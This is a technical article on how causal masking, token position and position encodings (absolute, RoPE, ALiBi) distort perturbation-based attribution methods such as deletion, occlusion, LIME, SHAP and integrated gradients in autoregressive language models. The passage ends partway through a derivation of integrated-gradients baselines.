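# Perturbation methods in autoregressive language models: how causal masking and token position undermine them

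## What do causal masks, position encodings and perturbation methods do?

Perturbation methods explain a machine-learning model's output by deliberately changing the input, or one of the model's internal states, and recording how the output changes. If hiding a word makes the model's answer much less likely, the word gets a high attribution score, a number for how much it contributed. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2013 and 2017 on image classifiers and fairly simple text classifiers. Others later applied them to language models.

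The most widely used language models today are autoregressive, which means they predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, then take that token as input for the next prediction. Two parts of their design, both absent from the image classifiers of 2013, determine how a change to one token affects the rest of the computation. The causal mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions, and the position encoding supplies information about where tokens are in the sequence.

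### From a prompt to the next token

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They built it for translation, with an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. Most autoregressive language models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only".

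Given the four-token prompt "The dog chased the", the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. These four vectors, one per position, pass through a stack of layers (six in the original transformer, 16 in a small recent model such as Llama-3.2-1B). In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

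For attention, the model computes three vectors from the state at each position: a query, a key and a value. Position $i$ compares its query with the keys of the positions it may read, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(\ell_{ik})},\qquad \ell_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, vectors with many entries would produce large scores and push the weights towards 0 or 1 early in training. The output at position $i$ is the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight $a_{ij}$. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

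The layer then adds the result to the existing state. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) gives the two steps as $\tilde h = h + \text{attention}(h)$ followed by $h' = \tilde h + \text{feedforward}(\tilde h)$. This chain of additions is the residual path. Because of it, a token's own embedding stays in the sum at its position through every layer, whatever else the layers add.

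After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, say "cat", appends it to the prompt and runs again.

The causal mask is the limit $k\le i$ in the formula. In practice, the model computes scores for all pairs and then sets those for later positions to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into zero. The mask exists so that the model can train on every position of a text at once without access to the tokens it must predict. A passage of $L$ tokens yields $L$ predictions, with an average of $(L+1)/2$ tokens of context (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021, *Train Short, Test Long*).

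BERT, the best-known model that reads in both directions, lets every position attend to every other (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). This rules out next-token training, because each word could indirectly influence its own prediction. BERT instead learns to recover the original tokens at a randomly chosen 15% of positions. Training puts a special mask symbol at 80% of those positions and a random token at 10%, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It uses this mixture because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model for a task. Devlin and colleagues note that their smaller BERT and OpenAI's first GPT have nearly identical architectures apart from the attention mask, which makes the comparison between the two kinds of model unusually clean.

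### What a change can reach

Under the causal mask, the state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ depends only on $h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}$. Replacing token 3 of the four-token prompt with a different token therefore leaves the states at positions 1 and 2 unchanged at every layer, because their embeddings are the same and each layer computes their new states from those two positions alone. The state at position 3 differs from the embedding onward. Position 4 starts with the same embedding but attends to position 3 in the first layer, so its state may change from that layer on.

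| Token replaced | State at 1 | State at 2 | State at 3 | State at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | may change | may change | may change | may change |
| 2 | identical | may change | may change | may change |
| 3 | identical | identical | may change | may change |
| 4 | identical | identical | identical | may change |

In general, changing token $j$ leaves the states at earlier positions unchanged at every layer, apart from rounding error, and may change any state from position $j$ onward. A later state may show no visible change if its position gives token $j$ very little weight. In BERT, every entry in the table would be "may change", because altering one word can affect the states on both sides of it.

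The rule also makes the key-value cache possible. Appending a token cannot alter any earlier state, so the model stores the keys and values it has already computed and computes only one new position for each new token. However, the cached entries for positions 2 onward still contain any information those positions received from token 1.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ wherever $i$ may attend to $j$. Information travels along the arrows, one step per layer. In two layers, information from token 1 can reach position 4 by four routes: it can stay at position 1 for the first step, go through position 2 or 3, or go straight to position 4 and stay there. Token 3 has two routes and token 4 has one. Early tokens therefore have more routes to the output than late ones,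 regardless of what the words mean.

### How position enters the computation

Attention by itself compares tokens by their content. Without a mask or a position encoding, shuffling the input only shuffles the states in the same way, so attention cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Designers commonly use three remedies.

Absolute position embeddings add a vector for the position to the vector for the token:

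$$e_t = E(x_t) + p_t$$

Vaswani and colleagues built $p_t$ from sines and cosines and found that learned vectors worked about equally well. GPT-3 used learned vectors. A table of learned vectors has no entries for positions beyond the longest training length.

Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed, adds nothing to the embedding. It rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to its position, and the two rotations combine so that only the difference survives in the score:

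$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)=q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k_j$$

$R_i$ rotates the entries of the vector in pairs. Some pairs rotate quickly, the fastest by one radian per token, and others rotate very slowly. Most open models now use RoPE or a variant of it.

ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", comes from Press and colleagues. It subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$\ell_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j-m\,(i-j)$$

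The slope $m$ is fixed for each head before training. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, so distance sharply lowers attention scores in some heads and barely affects them in others.

RoPE and ALiBi are relative encodings. If two tokens both move ten places to the right with their contents unchanged, the attention score between them stays the same. A model with a relative encoding still has some access to absolute position, because the causal mask supplies it. The clearest evidence comes from models with no position encoding at all. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such a model with 1.3 billion parameters and measured its perplexity, a score for prediction error where lower is better. It reached 13.10, against 13.05 for the same model with learned position embeddings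 and 12.51 with ALiBi. A BERT-style model, which has no causal mask, reached 147.18 without position encodings, against 4.06 with learned embeddings. They also trained small classifiers to read a token's position off the internal states of the autoregressive model without encodings. The classifiers did no better than chance at the first layer but could recover position within four layers. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the model's average loss from about 4 to about 11, which shows that it used their order.

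The four-token prompt shows how token order can affect a model without position encodings. If tokens 1 and 2 are swapped, the state at position 4 is unchanged after one layer, because it is computed from the same set of embeddings. But position 1 can attend to only one of the swapped tokens, while position 2 can attend to both, so the swap changes the states at those two positions. In the second layer, position 4 attends to the changed states. How the model uses this difference is less settled. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that it learns to count how many tokens each position can attend to. Wu and colleagues doubt that the mask imitates a position encoding and argue that it only favours the early part of the sequence.

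In models that do use RoPE, part of the leak comes from the denominator of the attention formula, which has $i$ terms for a token at position $i$. If all scores were equal, the token at position 2 would give its left-hand neighbour a weight of 1/2, while the token at position 4 would give its own left-hand neighbour 1/4, even though the relative distance is the same. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, estimated how much of the absolute-position signal in three models comes from the mask by removing the mask and measuring again. Over the first five positions, the mask's share was 80% in Qwen-2.5-3B, 62% in Llama-3.2-3B and 49% in Mistral-7B, and the rest came from the residual path. These shares assume that the two sources add up, which Ruscio et al. treat as approximate. The total signal falls about fourfold after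 the first five tokens and is small beyond 25, so a short test sentence lies almost entirely in the affected range.

### The perturbation methods

Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class at each stop. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and with the face hidden but a ball still visible the classifier switched to "tennis ball". For text, with $f$ the probability of the output of interest, the score of token $i$ is

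$$s_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }i)$$

This requires one extra run per token. To run the model "without" a token, the researcher may either delete it or replace it with something else.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many random combinations of parts and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each altered input $z$ has a list $z'$ of ones and zeros that records which parts are present. LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

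$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

while keeping the number of non-zero weights small. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes inputs close to the original count for more, and the weights $w$ are the attribution scores. For images the parts are patches, which LIME greys out; for text they are words in a bag, present or absent. One of their demonstrations was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed it relying on leftovers from message headers such as "Posting", a word that occurred in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them labelled atheism.

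SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each part the average change it makes when it joins a subset $S$ of the $M-1$ other parts:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

A four-token prompt has 16 subsets, and the number doubles with each further token, so practical versions evaluate only a sample of them. They must also define $f(S)$ when most of the input is missing. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that most models cannot take inputs with arbitrary gaps, so they average the model's output over possible values for the missing parts. The usual shortcut draws those values as if the parts of the input were independent, but words in a sentence depend on one another.

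Gradient methods make no visible change. They compute how the output would respond to a tiny one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps for image classifiers in this way, and the score is the size of the derivative, $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$. For a token, $x_i$ is the embedding vector, so a researcher must also boil many derivatives down to one number. The derivative can be near zero for an input that matters a great deal, if the output has levelled off at that point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, get round this by adding up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input:

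$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists five possible baselines for language models: zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text. It warns that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically.

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual edit as the smallest change to the input that would alter the model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought the idea into machine learning in 2017. In text, the edit usually replaces one word with another, such as "France" with "Italy", rather than deleting it.

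All these methods can disagree, which raises the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Two standard tests come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation marks as important:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r\text{ alone})$$

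Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90. If that falls to 0.20 without the marked tokens and to 0.85 with only the marked tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Both tests are perturbations, so a flaw in how a study removes tokens affects the explanation and the test of it. Bau Lab recommends token removal as the ground truth for checking other methods but also warns that it creates unnatural inputs.

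### What the methods take for granted

In the settings where these methods began, five assumptions were true, or close enough.

1. A part can be removed without moving the rest. A grey square leaves every other pixel where it was. The newsgroup classifier worked from a bag of single words, so there were no places to disturb. Deleting token 2 from a four-token prompt moves tokens 3 and 4 down by one and brings token 3 next to token 1.

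2. Something neutral can take its place. This was never quite safe even for images: *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion that uses random pixels, because a plain grey patch might itself register as a feature. BERT at least has a symbol that stood for a hidden word throughout its training. An autoregressive model normally has none, and any substitute is either a real token with a meaning of its own or an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those in the training data.

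3. No position is special by construction. A convolutional classifier applies the same filters all over the image. In an autoregressive model, position 1 can attend only to itself, so its state is the same whatever text follows, and in many trained models it also draws a large share of everyone else's attention (an attention sink). The last position is special too, since the next-token prediction comes from its state. BERT has a special token of its own at the front, so this assumption was already strained before autoregressive models took over.

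4. Removing information at one point removes it everywhere. That holds for a change to the input before the model runs. It fails for a change partway up. Erase the state at position 1 after the first of two layers, and three of token 1's four routes to position 4 remain open.

5. There is one output, and the input is fixed. The classifier that Zeiler and Fergus studied took a 224-by-224-pixel crop and returned one list of probabilities over 1,000 classes. A language model that writes a 200-token answer makes 200 predictions, each from an input one token longer than the last. Change a word of the prompt and the model may write a different first token, after which the original run and the altered run no longer share the same input. The researcher has to decide whether to hold the old answer in place and score it, or let the model write a new one.

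## What changes when a token is deleted from the prompt?

Researchers still use deletion to find out what a word contributed. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) applies it to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For each word the model wrote, the method removes one earlier word and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. Removing a word also shifts every later word to an earlier position, so the two versions differ inside the model by more than the missing word.

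### Deleting token 3 of six

The prompt "My dog never chased your cat" has six tokens if each word is one token. Deleting token 3, "never", reverses the meaning, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of that reversal. But software normally numbers the remaining five tokens 1 to 5, and this re-indexing moves "chased", "your" and "cat" one position earlier.

In a model with absolute position embeddings, "chased" now enters the first layer with the vector $p_3$ instead of $p_4$, "your" with $p_4$ instead of $p_5$, and "cat" with $p_5$ instead of $p_6$. Only "My" and "dog" keep their old states, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to later tokens. Sharir and Anandkumar (2023) encountered this problem in *Incrementally-Computable Neural Networks*, where they wanted to reuse a model's earlier computations while a user edits a document. Inserting a single token changed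 nearly all the token representations.

With RoPE or ALiBi, only distances count. The five remaining tokens form ten pairs, and six of those pairs span the gap:

| Pair | Distance in the original | After re-indexing | With the old indices kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased – dog | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| chased – My | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| your – dog | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| your – My | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| cat – dog | 4 | 3 | 4 |
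| cat – My | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| the four other pairs | 1 or 2 | same | same |

Deleting token $j$ from a prompt of $n$ tokens moves $(j-1)(n-j)$ pairs of the remaining tokens one position closer together. In a 100-token prompt, that is 98 pairs for token 2, 2,450 for token 50 and none for token 100. With absolute embeddings, the deletion changes the positions of $n-j$ tokens, so early deletions affect the most. These counts don't measure how much each move matters, but they show that the side effect varies with the deleted token's position. Deleting the last token moves no other tokens but causes a different problem, because the model then predicts the next token from the preceding token's state.

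With ALiBi, the deletion directly raises the attention score of each pair of tokens that spans it by the head's slope $m$, because the distance penalty shrinks by one step. For "cat", this multiplies the weights of "My" and "dog" by $e^m$ relative to those of "chased" and "your". The factor is 1.65 in a head with slope 1/2 and 1.004 in one with slope 1/256.

A one-position shift also affects RoPE unevenly. *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) divides the rotating pairs of numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B into fast, middle and slow bands. Its figures imply that moving one position turns the fastest pair in each band by 1, 0.009 and 0.0001 radians respectively, so the shift affects almost only the fast pairs. Some attention heads depend on those pairs. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes a head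 in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token whatever that token is, and traces such heads to RoPE's highest frequencies. After re-indexing, a head like this at "chased" would attend to "dog" instead of "never".

### Re-indexing against keeping the gap

A researcher can also keep the original position numbers, so that the five remaining tokens are at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. *VPRune* (2026) explains, for image tokens, that such gaps exist only in the numbering. The model still processes just five tokens. Every distance in the table keeps its original value, and in a model with absolute embeddings, every remaining token keeps its original position vector.

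Running both deletions gives a way to estimate the effect of the shift. Write $f$ for the probability of the output with the full prompt, $f_{\text{gap}}$ for the probability with token 3 deleted and the old indices kept, and $f_{\text{re}}$ for the probability after re-indexing. Then

$$f-f_{\text{re}}=(f-f_{\text{gap}})+(f_{\text{gap}}-f_{\text{re}})$$

If the three values are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, ordinary deletion gives the word a score of 0.30, and 0.10 of that comes only from the change in token positions. The effect of the position change can also be negative, in which case ordinary deletion understates the word's contribution.

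The largest published differences between re-indexing the remaining tokens and keeping their old indices come from models that read images as well as text. These models turn a picture into hundreds of tokens placed before the text, and engineers drop many of them to save computation. In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped half of the image tokens at regular intervals and asked the models to locate an object from a description. LLaVA-1.5 was right 56.1% of the time with all its tokens, 7.8% after pruning with re-indexing, and 47.1% after the same pruning with the old indices. For another model, Shikra, the figures were 87.7%, 7.8% and 80.1%. In both models, re-indexing caused most of the drop in accuracy.

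The result carries over to text only in part. Locating an object depends on where each patch sat in the picture, which the model learns from the index. In general question answering, where LLaVA scored 61.9% with all its tokens, pruning half of them lowered the score by 1.5 points with re-indexing and 0.5 without. Chien and colleagues also report that MiniGPTv2 fell from 87.4% to 18.6% when it lost 1% of its image tokens, two or three out of 256. The pruning rule in that test ranks tokens by importance and can feed them to the model in that order, so scrambled order is a likelier cause of the drop than the small shift in position.

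Extra runs cannot separate the effect of shifting positions from the effect of leaving a gap. With normal numbering, "My dog chased your cat" is an ordinary input. With a gap at position 3, it is unlike any input seen in training by a model trained only on consecutive indices. For example, a previous-token head at "chased" has no token one position back to attend to. If $f_{\text{gap}}$ and $f_{\text{re}}$ differ, the cause may be the shift, the unfamiliar gap or both. If they agree, the two effects may have cancelled.

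A gap in the position indices is less unusual for a model trained on such gaps. *PoSE* (2023) extends a model's context window by training it with skipped position indices, and Sharir and Anandkumar trained their model on randomly spaced indices to leave room for later insertions. Work on shrinking the key-value cache suggests that keeping the original indices and renumbering the remaining tokens can each cause problems. In *SelKV* (2026), keeping the original indices caused repetition loops in about 15% of outputs from short-context models, while renumbering could harm retrieval in long-context models that had lost more than 75% of their cached tokens.

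Keeping the old indices also fails to undo every effect of the deletion. "Cat" could originally attend to six positions, including its own, and can now attend to only five, regardless of its index. Measurements by Ruscio and colleagues suggest that this loss matters most in short prompts. The loss is the same in both deletions, so subtracting one result from the other does not reveal it. Both deletions also spread the attention that "never" used to receive over the remaining tokens, and both can make the prompt ungrammatical. Substituting another token avoids the shift but causes other problems.

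Each version of the prompt needs its own full run. Rotating the stored keys to new positions takes less computation, but *PatchKV* (2026) points out that this corrects only the position part of a key, not the content that later tokens absorbed from the old text. Huang and colleagues separated the two parts when they reordered prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the first layer, the change in rotation explained essentially all of the response. At layers 14 and 21, between 93.5% and 97.6% of the response came from states that earlier layers had altered.

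### How much does a shift change the output?

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) ran the first systematic test of how shifting a sentence's positions affects a model, when most large models still used absolute embeddings. They changed only the starting position, so that a sentence of $n$ tokens occupied positions $1+k$ to $n+k$ instead of 1 to $n$. All distances within the sentence stayed the same, and no earlier text could influence the result. They tested GPT-2 and OPT, which are autoregressive, along with RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, and BART, an encoder-decoder model. If a model had a special classification token at the front, they kept that token at the first position. They also put an end-of-sentence token before each sentence. Both choices improved the scores, so the reported damage is smaller than it would have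 been without them.

One test used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Shifting the sentences' token positions sharply lowered the scores of every model except RoBERTa, and the autoregressive models did worst. For GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity without a shift.

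Sinha and colleagues tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six standard tasks, with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt. Shifting the starting position lowered accuracy on most tasks, especially without examples. Yet many prompts did best at some non-zero start, and larger models were no steadier than small ones. The team also fine-tuned models at one shift and tested them at another, which lowered scores. Even models trained and tested at the same non-zero shift did worse than those trained and tested at zero.

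This now applies mostly to older models. *LeRoPE* (2026) notes that relative encodings have become the standard choice, and Sinha and colleagues say that their test does not apply to such encodings. They also shifted whole sentences by 100 positions or more, whereas deleting a token shifts only the tokens after it, by one position.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, lowered the smallest shift tested to 16 positions and included relative encodings. In four models with absolute embeddings, moving a whole text by 16 to 256 positions changed between 14% and 87% of the top next-token predictions. In four RoPE models it changed at most 0.038%, all of them near-ties. They also trained a small absolute-embedding model on number puzzles, and its success rate of 0.527 fell about as much after a shift of 16 (by 0.40) as after a shift of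 64 (by 0.39).

Moving the whole prompt therefore doesn't affect the output of RoPE and ALiBi models, apart from rounding, but changing the distances between tokens can, and deletion changes those distances. As a control, Zhang and colleagues left a gap in the position numbering just before the final question of a prompt, without removing any token. This is the same contrast as $f_{\text{gap}}$ against $f_{\text{re}}$, with a larger gap. Gaps of 16 to 1,024 positions changed accuracy significantly in 63 of 64 combinations of RoPE model and gap size, and in 19 of 20 for ALiBi. With a gap of 64, the largest change in accuracy in any model was 0.44.

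No published study appears to have measured the effect of a one-position shift on ordinary text in a current RoPE model. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) provides the closest evidence, but it covers only attention weights for a single sentence in BERT-type models, which are an older kind. Deleting "is" raised the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" from 0.07 to 0.12, while replacing "is" with the unknown-word token raised it only to 0.08. In current models, the way RoPE works suggests that a shift would have a small effect on most attention heads and a larger one on heads that track the previous token.

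### Padding, position indices and retokenisation

Some errors come from the software that runs the model. Researchers usually run the original prompt and its shortened versions in one batch. Prompts in a batch must be the same length, so the software adds a padding token to each shortened one.

If the padding goes on the right, the words keep positions 1 to 5 and the causal mask stops them from attending to it. But position 6 now holds the padding, so a script that takes its prediction from the last position will use the wrong state. Padding on the left avoids this, provided that the attention mask hides the padding and the position indices skip it. If the indices count the padding, "My" and "dog" move to positions 2 and 3, while "chased", "your" and "cat" stay at 4, 5 and 6. In a model with absolute embeddings, the deletion has moved the words before the cut instead of the words after it,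 and the attribution score depends on the other prompts in the batch.

Zhang and colleagues added padding tokens to the left of the input and counted them in the position indices. With 256 padding tokens, accuracy fell by 0.13 to 0.52 in their twelve absolute-embedding models, but changed by at most 0.0003 in the RoPE and ALiBi models in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit format bf16, shifting every index by 1,024 lowered the ALiBi models' accuracy by 0.28 to 0.36, because their software computes ALiBi's distance penalty from absolute positions and the rounding error grows with the index.

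Even if a study keeps the gap in the position indices, the numbering can go wrong when the model starts generating text. The cache holds five tokens after the deletion. If the software numbers the next token by counting cache entries, that token gets index 6, which "cat" already has. Conflicting indices can sharply reduce accuracy, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Let the Code LLM Edit Itself When You Edit the Code*. They deleted lines from Python files and asked DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B for the next line of code. On the hardest task, its output matched the true line in 29.0% of cases when they recomputed everything, 0.5% when they reused the cached keys with stale indices, and 28.9% when they reused the keys but corrected the indices. The cached states in both of the last two conditions had been computed with the deleted lines present, so the stale indices caused the drop.

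*Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) attributes a similar breakdown in Llama 3 to disrupted positions. The model could produce badly degraded text even when 99% of its cached tokens were kept. This evidence is weaker because the failures occurred in long sequences, and output also deteriorated as the context approached the model's length limit.

Deleting text can also change how the remaining text is tokenised. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that most widely used tokenisers do not guarantee that tokenising two pieces of text separately gives the same tokens as tokenising them together. Many treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one, so cutting "My" and its space from the front of the prompt can replace the token for "dog" with another. Cutting only the letters of "never" leaves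 two spaces in a row, and cutting the last word may leave a space at the end. A researcher can catch these changes by checking that the shortened text produces the original list of tokens minus the deleted ones.

Deleting directly from the token list avoids the problem for whole words but not for pieces of words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds that six RoPE models join the pieces of a split word within roughly the first 15% of their layers, so deleting one piece gives the model a different word almost from the start. Deleting all the pieces together is better, but removing a four-token word moves every later token four places earlier. Rare words usually split into more pieces than common ones, so deleting them causes a bigger shift as well as removing rarer content.

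## What can stand in for a token when the model has no mask symbol?

Replacing "never" instead of deleting it keeps "My dog never chased your cat" at six tokens, so "chased", "your" and "cat" stay at positions 4, 5 and 6. The replacement should carry no information. But if the model has no mask symbol like BERT's, the replacement has to be either a token the model has hardly ever seen or a real word with its own meaning.

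### The same problem in image classifiers and BERT

This problem appeared first in image classifiers. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels still held most of the useful information, so about 63 of the 76 lost points came from the altered photographs looking unlike those the original classifier was trained on.

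Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining as a test of explanations. For each attribution method, they removed the pixels it ranked highest from the training and test images and trained five new classifiers. If the method is good, the new classifiers should perform much worse. They checked this test on artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative. A deliberately reversed ranking looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, which showed that the ranking was wrong. However, the explanation was about the original classifier, not the retrained one, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness. Retraining is also usually too expensive for a large language model.

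In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out square patches of a photograph, a ResNet-50 classifier's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whatever the photograph showed. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. LIME explanations made with eight different fill colours agreed with each other only slightly more than random explanations did.

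A vision transformer splits an image into tokens, and dropping the tokens for a region largely avoided the bias. Each remaining token kept the encoding of its original position, so the equivalent in text is deleting a word without renumbering the others. Jain and colleagues remark that words, unlike pixels, are easy to remove, but this is too optimistic for a model that renumbers the remaining words.

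Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the fullest comparison for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers ten times each on two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways. They used the remaining accuracy to gauge how unfamiliar the input had become. Hiding tokens from attention and using the mask symbol preserved the most accuracy. Zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask symbol did, and deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than hiding tokens from attention. Averaging over words that another model proposed was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

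BERT-type models have the problem too, even though they have a mask symbol, because fine-tuning on complete sentences never includes it. Hase and colleagues give an extreme case, a BERT classifier fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. The training data contains no information about how to classify an input whose only word is masked, so the classifier's answer depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings.

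They also disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what goes wrong. They argue that, for one trained model, the replacement clearly caused the drop in confidence, but readers take the score as a sign of what the model learned from data when it partly reflects a random seed. They call such explanations "socially misaligned". This seems the better account, because it allows the measurement to be accurate and still misleading.

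To fix this, they added a heavily reduced copy of every training example. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing tokens and nearly erased the differences between replacements. The best comprehensiveness scores that a random search could find also fell by as much as 24 points, which means that some of the apparent quality of explanations for ordinary models had come from the models' odd behaviour on damaged text.

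### Unknown tokens, zero vectors, hidden tokens and other words

Replacing a token with an unknown token leaves the number and order of tokens unchanged. Mylonas and colleagues preferred the unknown token to the mask symbol even in BERT, because BERT is trained to predict masked tokens. If the model can recover the missing word from its neighbours, that word's attribution score is too low.

The unknown token is even less familiar to autoregressive models. Many of their tokenisers can encode any string as bytes, so the token almost never occurs in training. GPT-2 doesn't have one. Its only special token marks the end of a document, and putting that at position 3 makes "My dog" look like the end of some other text. A padding token has no meaning of its own, but software normally hides it from attention, so using one amounts to attention masking. If the software leaves it visible, it is another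 token the model was never trained to process.

A zero vector in place of the word's embedding also keeps every other token where it was. What it leaves behind depends on the position encoding. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the embedding, so position 3 still holds $p_3$, and the normalisation before the first attention layer scales this up to the usual size. In a RoPE model, nothing is left. If the model has no bias terms, the query, key and value at position 3 are all zero in the first layer. But a score of zero is not the same as no score. Suppose the other scores at "chased" are zero as well:

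$$\text{zero vector: } a_{43}=\frac{e^0}{4e^0}=\frac14,\qquad \text{hidden token: } a_{43}=0$$

"Chased" then puts a quarter of its attention on an empty value. Position 3 has a zero query, so it attends equally to every position the causal mask allows and collects information from "My" and "dog". From the second layer on, later tokens can get that information from position 3, so the blank becomes a second source for the earlier text.

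Inseq, an open-source attribution toolkit, also works on embeddings. By default, its occlusion method replaces one token's whole vector with a baseline vector. The code then takes the absolute value of the result, so "never" would get the same score whether it raised or lowered the output's probability by the same amount.

Hiding a token leaves it in the text but sets every later position's attention weight on it to zero. If this is done in every layer, no other position can attend to position 3, and the other positions' states are the same as if the token had been deleted and the remaining tokens had kept their old indices. Hiding therefore preserves the distances between the remaining tokens, but it creates the same unfamiliar gap in the indices and redistributes the attention that "never" used to receive. Software that numbers positions by counting visible tokens will close the gap without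 warning, which turns the experiment into ordinary deletion. Hiding also cannot remove the last token of a prompt, because the next-token prediction comes from that token's own state.

Replacing a token with another real word avoids unfamiliar vectors, but the score then compares the two words. Suppose the output has a probability of 0.90 with "never", 0.85 with "rarely" and 0.30 with "often". "Never" scores 0.05 against "rarely" and 0.60 against "often", and both scores are correct. Averaging over many random words makes the score less dependent on one choice, though most random words produce nonsense ("My dog sandwich chased your cat"). A similar word works better when the question is a comparison, such as whether the answer changes if the prompt names Italy instead of France. The new word must also have the same number of tokens as the old one, or the tokens after it change position.

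### The baseline of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follow a straight line from a baseline to the real input, so the baseline replaces every token at once. Hase and colleagues used a row of mask embeddings as the baseline. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) used zero vectors and took five steps along the line.

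With absolute position embeddings, the researcher also has to decide whether the position vectors stay in the baseline. For a zero baseline, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, the two options are

$$e_t(\alpha)=\alpha E(x_t)+p_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad e_t(\alpha)=\alpha\,\bigl(E(x_t)+p_t\bigr)$$

On the left, the baseline is a row of empty positions in the right order, and the score covers only the word. On the right, the baseline has no position vectors either. If $\bar g_t$ is the average derivative at position $t$ along that line, the score becomes

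$$\text{IG}_t=\bar g_t\cdot E(x_t)+\bar g_t\cdot p_t$$

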